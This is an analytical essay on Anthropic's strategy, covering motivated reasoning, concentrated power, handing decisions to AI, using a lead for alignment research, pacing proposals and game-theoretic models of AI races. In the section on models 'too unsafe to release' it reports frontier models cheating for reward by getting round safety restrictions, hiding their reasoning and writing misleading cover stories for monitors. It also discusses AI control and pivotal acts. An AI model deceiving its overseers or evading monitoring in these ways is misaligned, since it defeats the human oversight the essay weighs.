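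Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers who might have weaker safeguards. In a subscriber update that Reece (2026) quoted, Thompson wrote that he saw a hard-nosed business decision to cut off would-be competitors, while Anthropic's "true believers" saw a regrettable safety measure. Both descriptions fit. Anthropic also cited a general worry about the pace of AI development, but that worry applies equally to its own research, which Claude was already speeding up. Restricting other developers while exempting itself makes sense only if Anthropic is safer than they are, which is the most self-flattering of the assumptions that Sun identified.

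Thompson thinks the safety talk works because the staff believe it. He doesn't regard it as a cover story, but he thinks the belief excuses "decision after decision". Researchers get to create what he calls a machine god while also being the people who care about its dangers. He calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that the resulting policies are good for business. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and has often been right. He both respects and fears how Anthropic's talent, mission and business align.

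Leslie goes too far when he concludes that Anthropic's leaders effectively want "power over everything and everyone". He infers this from their wish to decide how customers use Claude and their apparent belief that nobody else should build frontier models. But companies often forbid customers from using their products to build competing ones, and a supplier that limits the use of its own product is not claiming control over other companies' products.

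### How to tell motivated reasoning from luck

Motivated reasoning means accepting weaker evidence for a conclusion one wants to be true than for an unwelcome one. It doesn't require lying. It can happen in a company even when every employee is fairly careful, because their errors are all in the same direction and so don't cancel out.

Suppose staff try to choose the safest option, but their estimate of its safety is *S* + *kB*, where *S* is its true safety benefit, *B* is its benefit to the company, and *k* is their bias, which would be zero if they were impartial. If *k* is 0.1, an option worth ten units to the company looks one unit safer than it is. The company will still make large sacrifices when the safety case is overwhelming, but will tend to favour itself in close calls. Large sacrifices therefore show that Anthropic cares about safety, but not that its judgement is unbiased.

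Leslie's "always" is too strong. The 2022 delay of Claude, which he also attributes to good intentions, let OpenAI take the consumer market, and several of the decisions Amodei listed in October cost Anthropic sales. The clash with the Pentagon is a good test because it was expensive at first and profitable later. d'Ancona (2026) recounts in *Inside the cult of Anthropic* that in autumn 2025 the company put a $200 million deal at risk by refusing to let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Amodei would not allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. In February 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI took the business. But people who disliked OpenAI's decision cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions, and Claude rose to number one in the app rankings.

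Critics can count this as another case in which good intentions benefited Anthropic. But when Amodei refused, he could not have counted on the public rewarding him, and the government's label might have driven away far more business than the one contract. The episode is good evidence that he will take a serious commercial risk on principle. It is much weaker evidence about whether he would give up Anthropic's place at the frontier, because the refusal did not require that.

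There are also innocent reasons for safety and profit to coincide. Businesses want models that behave predictably, and commercial success brings influence over policy, as CA23 argued. Selection is another. If ten groups of idealists had tried to build safe AI and nine had adopted principles that left them unable to raise money, people would now be writing essays about the tenth. Its principles would fit its finances suspiciously well even if its founders had never compromised. This explanation is fairer to Amodei than Leslie's, but hardly more reassuring. It would mean that Anthropic's ideals have survived because the company could afford to keep them, and nobody knows what will happen to them when it can't.

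Close calls are the better test, and a few are public. Anthropic used reassuring wording in the public version of its August risk report, and in 2025 it narrowed its protections against theft by employees at the last minute. Both judgements suited the company, but critics chose them for that reason, so we can't tell from them how often close calls favour Anthropic. Someone with inside access but no shares, such as METR or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could compile a fairer list. Employees could also write down in advance what evidence would persuade them to let Anthropic fall behind its competitors. Shaya Zarkesh's letter suggests that they would require very strong evidence.

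Money is an obvious source of bias, even for people who don't know how to spend it. By d'Ancona's figures, the founders were worth an average of $26.7 billion each at the first trade on the day of the share sale, and the staff an average of $59 million. A founder with the average holding who gave away 80% would keep more than $5 billion. Staff who don't care about money could also be biased. If they have worked twelve-hour days for years because they think the company may save the world, they have strong reasons not to discover that it is making things worse.

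### "Anthropic are the Good Guys"

Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic in a junior role from late 2022 to spring 2023. Despite its title, *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) is a critique, though Vendrov thinks many of the people there are sincerely trying to do good. He compares the founders to the physicists at Los Alamos after the first nuclear test, who felt that they had to grow up and take responsibility for the world. In a scene he admits he made up, the founders decide at the Burning Man festival that nobody else can do what is needed. They want knowledge and the trust of governments, and think they can have both without wanting power.

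Vendrov thinks the organisation they created is nonetheless "optimized for the accumulation of power". He says people there will generally do whatever makes Anthropic more powerful unless it would make them look like the bad guys, or at least worse than Sam Altman. He thinks they want to look good to themselves, to one another, to thinkers they admire and to history, and that Anthropic makes "serious sacrifices" to that end, so he isn't accusing them of mere publicity-seeking. He attributes this to Anthropic's size, because thousands of people can coordinate only on a very simple message like "we are the good guys", and working out what is actually good is too complicated.

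If Vendrov is right that Anthropic mainly has to look better than its rivals, its standards should slip when theirs do, and it should behave worse where its chosen audience can't see. A theory of sincere concern for safety doesn't predict either. The leaked draft bill gives some support to the second prediction, because it was much friendlier to developers than Amodei's public statements had been. Anthropic's decision to let METR see internal data counts against that prediction. But Vendrov's theory is hard to test, because the staff are part of the audience, which therefore sees almost everything the company does.

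Vendrov also compares Anthropic to an empire. People defended the US invasion of Iraq by saying that Saddam Hussein's regime was worse, although the war killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. He acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't wage war, but argues that being better than an enemy doesn't justify everything one does to defeat it. When he worked there, he says, its policy staff aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser on AI, and so to influence matters as large as whether America goes to war with China.

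His other essay better describes how motivated reasoning feels from the inside. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls joining to help decide how AI could benefit people, then finding the company pursuing products such as automated customer support. The revenue from these would help it raise money for bigger models and more research. He doubted that the alignment work would succeed on more powerful systems, but "the arguments are very persuasive", and he could not win any of them. So he told himself to work harder and find better evidence. He warns that he wrote this from memory about a short, emotional period. His experience shows how a company of clever people can wear down a doubt without answering it, though it doesn't show that their arguments were wrong.

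D'Ancona is harsher, calling Anthropic's story one of "hubris presenting itself as morality" and its people "brilliant but feckless". He first describes its good deeds fairly, which makes the article more persuasive than its title. But people who are certain of their own virtue are sometimes right, even though that certainty is a character flaw. Vendrov's account is more useful because he describes an organisation that could go wrong even if nobody in it were arrogant.

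### Would a divided company be safer?

Leslie finds Anthropic very unified, with staff who think and talk like Amodei, while OpenAI has "warring factions". He is starting to wonder whether the unified company is the more dangerous one. Thompson's respect and fear have much the same cause. Amodei works hard to keep people together. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), summarising a Washington Post report, describes long memos and twice-monthly all-staff talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". The joke suggests they keep some distance from the message.

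Other reporting makes the company look less united. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tension among true believers, people hoping to profit from the share sale, and effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers. In August, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that Amodei worried about people joining for the wrong reasons, and that interviewers were asking candidates bluntly about money. Such questions are a sensible way to keep out people who only want to get rich, but they also make the staff more alike.

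Anthropic's employees disagree about some things, but there is less sign of disagreement that can stop the company from doing something, which Leslie's argument requires. Hubinger could say that Jacob Coxon was right about the danger and keep working there while the company kept building. If everyone accepts that Anthropic must stay ahead, they can argue freely about everything else without slowing it down. If Vendrov is right that the staff are the audience Anthropic most wants to impress, their standards limit what it can do, and those limits will loosen if the sceptics leave.

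But factions make a company safer only if one of them can block decisions and has a reason to stay. OpenAI's most important internal quarrel ended with the Amodeis and their colleagues leaving to found Anthropic, which became a second company racing at the frontier. Thompson thinks later conflicts at OpenAI sent Anthropic more talent.

### Kings, companies and who should hold the power

Leslie objects to giving Anthropic so much power even if its employees are as well-intentioned as they think. He writes that people in the West concluded, after a few hundred years of trial and error, that kings should be "tightly constrained" or abolished. Some kings were good, but subjects could not reliably tell in advance who would rule well, and a good king might change, or die and leave the crown to a bad one. Constraints protect people in all these cases. Leslie thinks any one man or company that acquired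 the power Anthropic expects would probably use it destructively.

Amodei does not have a king's power yet. In June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to disable both models for every customer. But Sun's essay concerns a future in which Anthropic might be stronger than the government. Courts and regulators would then lose control of the company just when they most needed it, so the constraints have to be in place before that. By this standard the draft bill was a worse mistake than its drafters seem to have thought, because it would have made it harder for the government to stop a company that expects to become more powerful than the government.

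Anthropic's defenders could reply that someone will hold this power, and Leslie himself names Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Xi Jinping as alternatives. If Congress restricted only Anthropic, one of them might benefit. But a constitution limits whoever holds office, so Leslie's comparison supports limits on every developer, which is close to what Amodei has asked for. Leslie credits him for asking Congress to let companies coordinate a slowdown, but notes that this request could also be self-interested.

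People outside Anthropic also have no particular reason to accept its opinion of itself. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu reasons about the race much as Anthropic does, and takes part because other companies would build their models even if DeepSeek's researchers slacked off. But Liu's answer to the question of power is that frontier AI should be open and cheap for everyone.

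Open release would prevent one company from hoarding the technology, but it doesn't easily solve Leslie's problem, because anyone could then remove the protections against making weapons. The similarity between the two arguments is more revealing, because developers in both countries cite each other as the reason they can't stop. Each can sincerely believe its own side is the better one to hold the power, but at most one of them is right.

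### Should people hand decisions to AI?

Four days after Leslie's essay, the argument about power moved from companies to AI itself. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing its help becomes irrational or even unethical. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and its description of "a consensus" among "some employees" doesn't specify how many agree.

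Mills also cited Amodei's public statements. In February he told the New York Times that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The same month, while refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, he told CBS that democracies might eventually need such weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps using judgements derived from human values. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

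Amodei replied on X the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and said AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes". He said he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks on the topic.

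His distinction answers the more sensational version of the charge and applies to most of the remarks. A person who lets a computer drive, for example, has not given up free will. The distinction applies less well to the 2024 passage, because deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do. Still, he was describing one possibility, and nothing in these quotations shows that he wants AI to rule.

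Amodei's rivals had been using the contrast to their advantage. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning, because they repeat slogans about human control without making their products any different. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*. Amodei has a point, because OpenAI and Meta are also building AI that does more and more without people, and they give up nothing by defending human agency. They also have as much commercial reason to sound reassuring as Anthropic has to sound responsible.

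The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, worries about a loss of control that Amodei's distinction would miss. He fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science, because the systems that run them will be too complicated. People could lose control by handing AI one sensible task at a time, without anyone voting to let it govern. Amodei sees the same danger in AI research, where he wants meaningful human supervision of systems that build their successors. Anthropic would also gain power from each decision people handed to Claude, because it trains the model and wrote its constitution.

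## Whether a lead can be turned into safety, late November

Amodei denied that he wanted AI to govern, but that left open what Anthropic would do if it built a superintelligence first. In a long essay posted on 29 November, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the LessWrong user CA23 tried to infer the answer from the company's conduct. The essay sets out the best case for the strategy before criticising it.

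According to CA23, Anthropic is racing to build "the most capable AI it thinks it can control". Researchers usually say that a developer controls an AI if the developer's monitoring and restrictions would prevent a disaster even if the AI tried to cause one. This is a weaker condition than alignment, because a controlled system can have bad aims as long as it can't act on them. Once Anthropic had built that system, it would stop adding capability and burn its lead, which means doing alignment research in the time before a rival catches up. It would then finish the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself until it far exceeds people, and gamble on a "pivotal act". A pivotal act is a single decisive action that makes the world much safer, such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence.

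CA23 calls this a "revealed" strategy, a term borrowed from economists, who infer what people want from what they choose. Some of it matches what Anthropic has published. In January Amodei wanted the democracies to use their lead over China to build AI more carefully. In version 3 of the RSP, Anthropic promises a delay if it is clearly ahead with a model that could double the pace of AI progress. The pivotal act has much less support there, since Amodei says AI should answer to democratic processes.

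Amodei also rejected the racing part the next day, though he wasn't replying to CA23. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that the race to the top is about setting an example for the industry, not about finishing a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one. But he also says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so he does want to win at least one race. He admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage that tension.

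Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any AI company has worked out how its plan ends. He asks how far their plans amount to letting their own AIs take over the world for the right reasons. In his view, most of the companies' leaders know that people don't want this but have nothing better to offer. They talk about doing something democratic and hope that people and wiser AIs will figure out the rest. The only alternative he considers less bad is not building superintelligence. If he is right, CA23 gives Anthropic too much credit for having an ending in mind.

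### The case for the strategy

One of CA23's six arguments in Anthropic's favour is that "existential security", a lasting state in which humanity is in little danger of destroying itself, is very hard to reach, and that turning a lead into safety is one of very few fully laid-out plans for reaching it. But the plan has a large gap. Hubinger said in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, so it would mostly be using the time from its lead to look for one.

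CA23 also says the strategy might be the best one available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. The main danger would then be that the wrong people build superintelligence first, and speed would help prevent that. But if alignment is that easy, Anthropic doesn't need to use its lead to work on it, so this argument supports racing but not the pause that is meant to make racing safe.

A less comfortable argument is that Anthropic might be justified in gathering power because people today are not very moral. Leslie's objection applies, since Anthropic's leaders are also people of today. The argument works only if they are better than whoever would otherwise hold the power, or would pass it on to something wiser than themselves, which is the handover Mowshowitz fears.

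CA23 also argues from Anthropic's record, saying that the company's commercial success brings policy influence and that its models are obviously less "prosaically misaligned" than OpenAI's, meaning that they misbehave less in ordinary ways. OpenAI's agents caused the Hugging Face incident, while Anthropic says its own incidents were milder. The difference is a good reason to prefer Claude today, but it is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might be able to misbehave only when nobody was checking.

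CA23 says Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Amodei's new essay describes one way this happens. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says after a few candidates do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused training after the summer's incidents with rogue agents. Fortune (2026) wrote that they now seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety, but that neither wanted to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable model. This reluctance limits what the race to the top can achieve, because the race works best for practices that do little to weaken a company's competitive position.

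### How large is Anthropic's lead?

CA23's first objection to burning the lead is that the lead will be small, probably less than a month, when Anthropic reaches the most capable AI it can control. CA23 bases this forecast on the current situation, but outsiders can't measure even today's gap because the leading companies keep their best models private.

The best evidence for a bigger lead is that a Chinese model took about eight months to come close to Mythos at exploiting software flaws. But that comparison covers only one skill and a developer in another country. To use its lead for safety, Anthropic has to be ahead of its closest rival anywhere, which is probably OpenAI.

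The two companies looked close in November. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs at both had shocked researchers. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, while an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. This evidence can't show whether a lead was three weeks or three months, but CA23's estimate is plausible, and a much longer lead over OpenAI would be surprising.

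Faster progress would not necessarily give Anthropic more time. Suppose a rival follows the same path as Anthropic, *L* months behind. If Anthropic stops, the rival catches up *L* months later, however fast the two were progressing. Recursive self-improvement could therefore make the gap in ability enormous without giving Anthropic any more time. The lead in months would grow if Anthropic's AI sped up its research more than rivals' AI sped up theirs at the same stage, and shrink if rivals copied Anthropic's methods or stole its models.

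AI could, however, make each month more productive. If it speeds up alignment research by a factor of *m*, a pause of *L* months produces as much as *mL* months of ordinary work. METR roughly estimates that Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast on well-specified tasks, a speedup that would turn one month into two. In September Amodei thought one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. To get that much from a single month, AI would have to speed up alignment research overall by a factor of 12 to 24, even if some experiments can't be hurried.

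Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks even two years would be too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says he does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for AI companies' "nebulous plans" to have AI accelerate the safety research. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

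Amodei writes in the new essay that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, though he acknowledges that Amodei doesn't say so. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. If Amodei is right about how hard the problem is, a short lead is worth far more than if Lifland is right.

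Lifland would also use a lead, in his case America's over China, and he would start now. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, while governments try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. The strategy that CA23 describes is to wait. The one real advantage of waiting is that more capable models can do more of the research and teach researchers more about dangerous systems. But waiting works only if Anthropic can recognise the most capable AI it can control before it builds one it can't.

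### "Too unsafe to release"

Anthropic may already be near that limit. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The sources said that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that researchers had found no technical solution. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, but others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

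Mills describes two causes. The first is that both companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting round safety restrictions. The second involves the reasoning that models write out before they act, which researchers have long read to monitor them. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" to satisfy whoever is checking. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

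The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small minority of two large workforces. But if they are right about the tests, Anthropic should already be giving up its lead to work on safety under the strategy CA23 attributes to it. A company can't safely leave alignment research to a system that may be deceiving it, so it has to stop racing well before it loses control of the system.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse and still let the companies sell products built on the models. But it would do little about recursive self-improvement, because the companies could still use the models to build their successors, and fewer outsiders could see what the models could do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility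 starts in training. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed out that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to do more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The pretraining delay is significant because it postpones the next model, whereas the sacrifices Amodei listed in October mostly restricted who could use a finished one. Zarkesh's letter also mentions the delay, and adds that Anthropic moved a substantial number of its capabilities researchers to safety work. In both cases Anthropic gave up a little of its lead without waiting for its rivals. How much this proves depends on how long the delay lasted and whether the researchers stay in safety work.

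Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profits over safety. Hubinger had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

### Zarkesh on distrust

CA23 ends with suggestions for Anthropic and its employees. Shaya Zarkesh had written to the employees three days earlier. Zarkesh had spent much of the three months since resigning in hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media, and came out of them more worried about how Anthropic sees its rivals.

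Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. Zarkesh thinks this gives the company an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors, especially Sam Altman and OpenAI, because the better they look, the harder it is to defend Anthropic's own acceleration. Employees have a personal incentive too, because those who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful. Zarkesh did not fully see this motivated reasoning until after leaving.

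This adds to Leslie's and Vendrov's accounts of motivated reasoning, which mainly concern how Anthropic's staff judge their own company. A bias in how they judge other companies is more dangerous for a slowdown. If OpenAI does something careful, a fair observer should trust it a little more, but someone whose life's work depends on OpenAI being careless will look for a selfish motive and can usually find one.

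Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic's net effect on the world is hard to justify. In Zarkesh's view, Anthropic accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, by giving Chinese developers a model whose outputs they could use to train their own, and by pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh believes the company's "dogmatic and hawkish" views of China and its competitors have also held back cooperation. These are an insider's judgments rather than measurements, and OpenAI and Google had strong reasons of their own to automate AI research. In the letter, Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with important precedents on safety and transparency and says the company could still have an extraordinary influence for good.

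Zarkesh gives a recent example of safety giving way to competition. Anthropic decided to stop offering "zero data retention", under which it stores none of a business customer's data, then reversed the decision. If it needed the data to protect Fable 5's safeguards, as it had said in June, the reversal made misuse harder to catch.

EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) applied this to the race to the top, saying that Anthropic's example may have little effect on other companies without trust and cooperation. Amodei's story about recruits partly answers this. A company that is losing candidates has a reason to copy a popular safety practice even if it despises Anthropic. But a company that slows down while its rivals don't will fall behind, so it has to believe that the others are keeping to the agreement, and recruits can't tell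 it whether they are.

### OpenAI's olive branch

On 22 November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of its models' pretraining loss. Zarkesh wants former colleagues to take this more seriously than any other move by a rival. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token (a word or part of one) a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the published figure is an average over many tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model with a perplexity of four is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

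AI companies guard these numbers, which show how good a company's base models are and how fast those models are improving. OpenAI published its own without any assurance that competitors would do the same, and Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch". Altman called the post OpenAI's most important publication in a while. It included a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

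Zarkesh acknowledges that OpenAI may expect limits based on perplexity to suit its own competitive position. The disclosure is still a fairly credible sign that OpenAI wants an agreement, because it can't take the information back if none follows. But Anthropic redacted METR's report on the grounds that the details could help others go faster. The same concern applies to OpenAI's figures, and competitors may also have learned from them how hard they need to work to keep up.

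One advantage of using loss to pace the industry is that companies could compare it early, before they turn a base model into a product. But the comparison is fair only if every company tests on the same text, and OpenAI tested on its own code. Zarkesh calls loss a very rough guide to how much harm a model can do, because reinforcement learning, alignment work and safety filters all change a model's behaviour after pretraining. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss the stage of training when, according to Mills, models learn to cheat. Shared tests of capability and alignment would be closer to what people care about, but Zarkesh thinks they may be too difficult to run as failures become harder to measure.

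### Fourteen days

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines Anthropic's own proposals for a law. It would require companies to assess their models' risks, have those models tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier. In October Anthropic was unsure whether it could turn pacing into legislation, so the outline is progress. The company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised in September. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

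The OpenAI and Anthropic proposals could work well together. A published loss figure is easy to compare but hard for outsiders to verify, while an evaluator inside the company can check the figure and notice dangers it doesn't reflect. Zarkesh warns that even with evaluators, some cases will be ambiguous, and in those each company will have to trust the others to respect the spirit of the agreement.

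Amodei still rejects a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a stronger promise than the RSP contains, and it is hard to reconcile with his argument that if one company stops, others will carry on. If stopping would be right when AI can't be built safely, then having rivals is not always a good enough reason to continue. Amodei would need to say what evidence would change his mind.

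Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and "a first small step". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at how inadequate the promise was. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a more accurate reading of the proposal, and that the driver needs to stop.

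Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach the critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by less than 84 days, because Anthropic can continue its research with people and older models during each wait. The wait is more useful as a chance to test a new model before it starts helping to build the next one, though two weeks is a short time for that if the model can hide its reasoning.

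The generosity of the offer depends on the size of Anthropic's lead. If the company is several months ahead, it can easily give up two weeks. If CA23 is right that the lead will be less than a month, two weeks could be more than half of it.

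## When a safety-focused lab should race

Even if Anthropic had kept every promise its founders made, it would still face the general question of whether a careful company can make the world safer by joining a race it thinks is dangerous. Anthropic has always said yes, but it has never published the calculation needed to check that answer, a comparison of the risk of catastrophe if the careful lab stays out with the risk if it joins.

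### Comparing the risks

If only the rivals race, the risk is *R*. If the careful lab joins, it has a chance *q* of building the decisive system first, and its own system carries a risk *a*. Its entry also adds *h* to the risk by making everybody hurry, and removes *x* by getting rivals to copy its better practices. The total risk with the lab in the race is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*R* + *h* − *x*, so joining lowers the risk only if *q*(*R* − *a*) + *x* is greater than *h*.

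Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 30% if a rival wins and 20% if the careful lab wins, and that the careful lab would win 30% of the time if it joined the race. Joining would then cut the total risk from 30% to 27% (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 30 = 27). If the lab's entry also added four points through haste, the total would be 31% and joining would do harm. If its entry added those four points but its example removed two, the total would be 29% and joining would help.

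The lab in this example is a third safer than its rivals, but this lowers the overall risk by only three points because the lab usually loses the race. Even a lab that posed no danger would lower it by only nine. A faster race raises the risk whoever wins, so a small acceleration can cancel a large safety advantage.

The same calculation applies to how hard a lab should race. Raising its chance of winning from 10% to 30% gains two points, which is worthwhile only if the extra haste adds less than two points of risk. A lab could therefore do good by staying just behind the frontier but do harm by pushing the frontier forward. Amodei's answer is that *x* grows too, because the race to the top works much better from the front.

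Estimates of the inputs are poor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates of the overall risk as low as 5 to 10%, the medians in surveys of AI researchers, and as high as 75%, for a rapid takeoff with almost no safety effort. If *R* is 5%, a lab that is a third safer and wins 30% of the time gains half a percentage point. If *R* is 75%, it gains seven and a half. The gap between *R* and *a* is even harder to estimate, because the evidence that Claude behaves better than its competitors concerns today's models. For *h*, there is little beyond guesses about how many years earlier the industry took off because of the founders' work.

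There is more evidence about *x*, since rivals copied the first Responsible Scaling Policy. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April, the computer scientist David Bau wrote in *Dario's weird race to the top* (2026) that the race to the top was working, "at least so far". The delay counts towards *x* only if it leads other companies to restrain themselves.

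The founders could have been wrong to start a lab and still be right to continue. In the version where joining raised the risk from 30% to 31%, suppose that three of the four points added by haste are irreversible, because rivals have already learned the methods and raised the money. Closing the lab would then raise the risk from 31% to 33%, so it should stay open. This conclusion is convenient for people who have already started, and it fails if each new model adds more haste.

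The formula also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If both the lab and its rivals build dangerous systems, and either could fail independently, the combined risk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%, so joining is much worse than staying out. This matters for Anthropic because in the race to the top, several companies would be at the frontier together, which is closer to this case than to one where only the winner's system is dangerous.

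### How racing erodes safety

The example treats the careful lab's 20% risk as fixed, but competition can change it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of how this happens.

In their model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between zero (no precautions) and one (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Teams value their own success at one, a disaster at zero and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, ranging from zero, when they don't mind who wins, to one, when they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

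Take the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth *se*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). (If that comes to more than one, they choose complete safety.)

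With *μ* = 2 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero. The risk is 33% with three teams and 60% with five. Halving the enmity between the five teams cuts it to 20%. A higher *μ* also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams and the same settings, the risk rises from zero to 33% if each team knows its own capability, and to 42% if each also knows the other's. In that second case the more capable team always wins, but it has to give up enough safety to deter the other, so how careful it can be depends on its lead.

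There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

All the teams in this model dislike disaster equally, but an extra team usually raises the risk because competition makes everyone cut corners. A careful lab therefore can't assume that good intentions will keep its own risk at 20%. People seem to respond to competition in a similar way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice.

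The finding about knowledge has held up less well. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) shows that it depends on the assumption that even a tiny lead decides the race. If luck also matters, it is often safer for all competitors to know each other's capabilities, because those who learn that they are far apart stop cutting corners. In the same model, the losers' systems can also cause disasters. This possibility makes racing more dangerous, partly because each competitor can rely on the others' precautions instead of taking its own.

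*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another reason for openness. In its model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the firms can hide new capabilities until release, either can build a larger lead before the other reacts, so mutual restraint is harder to sustain. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their strongest models private, which makes embedded evaluators more valuable than the 2013 model implies.

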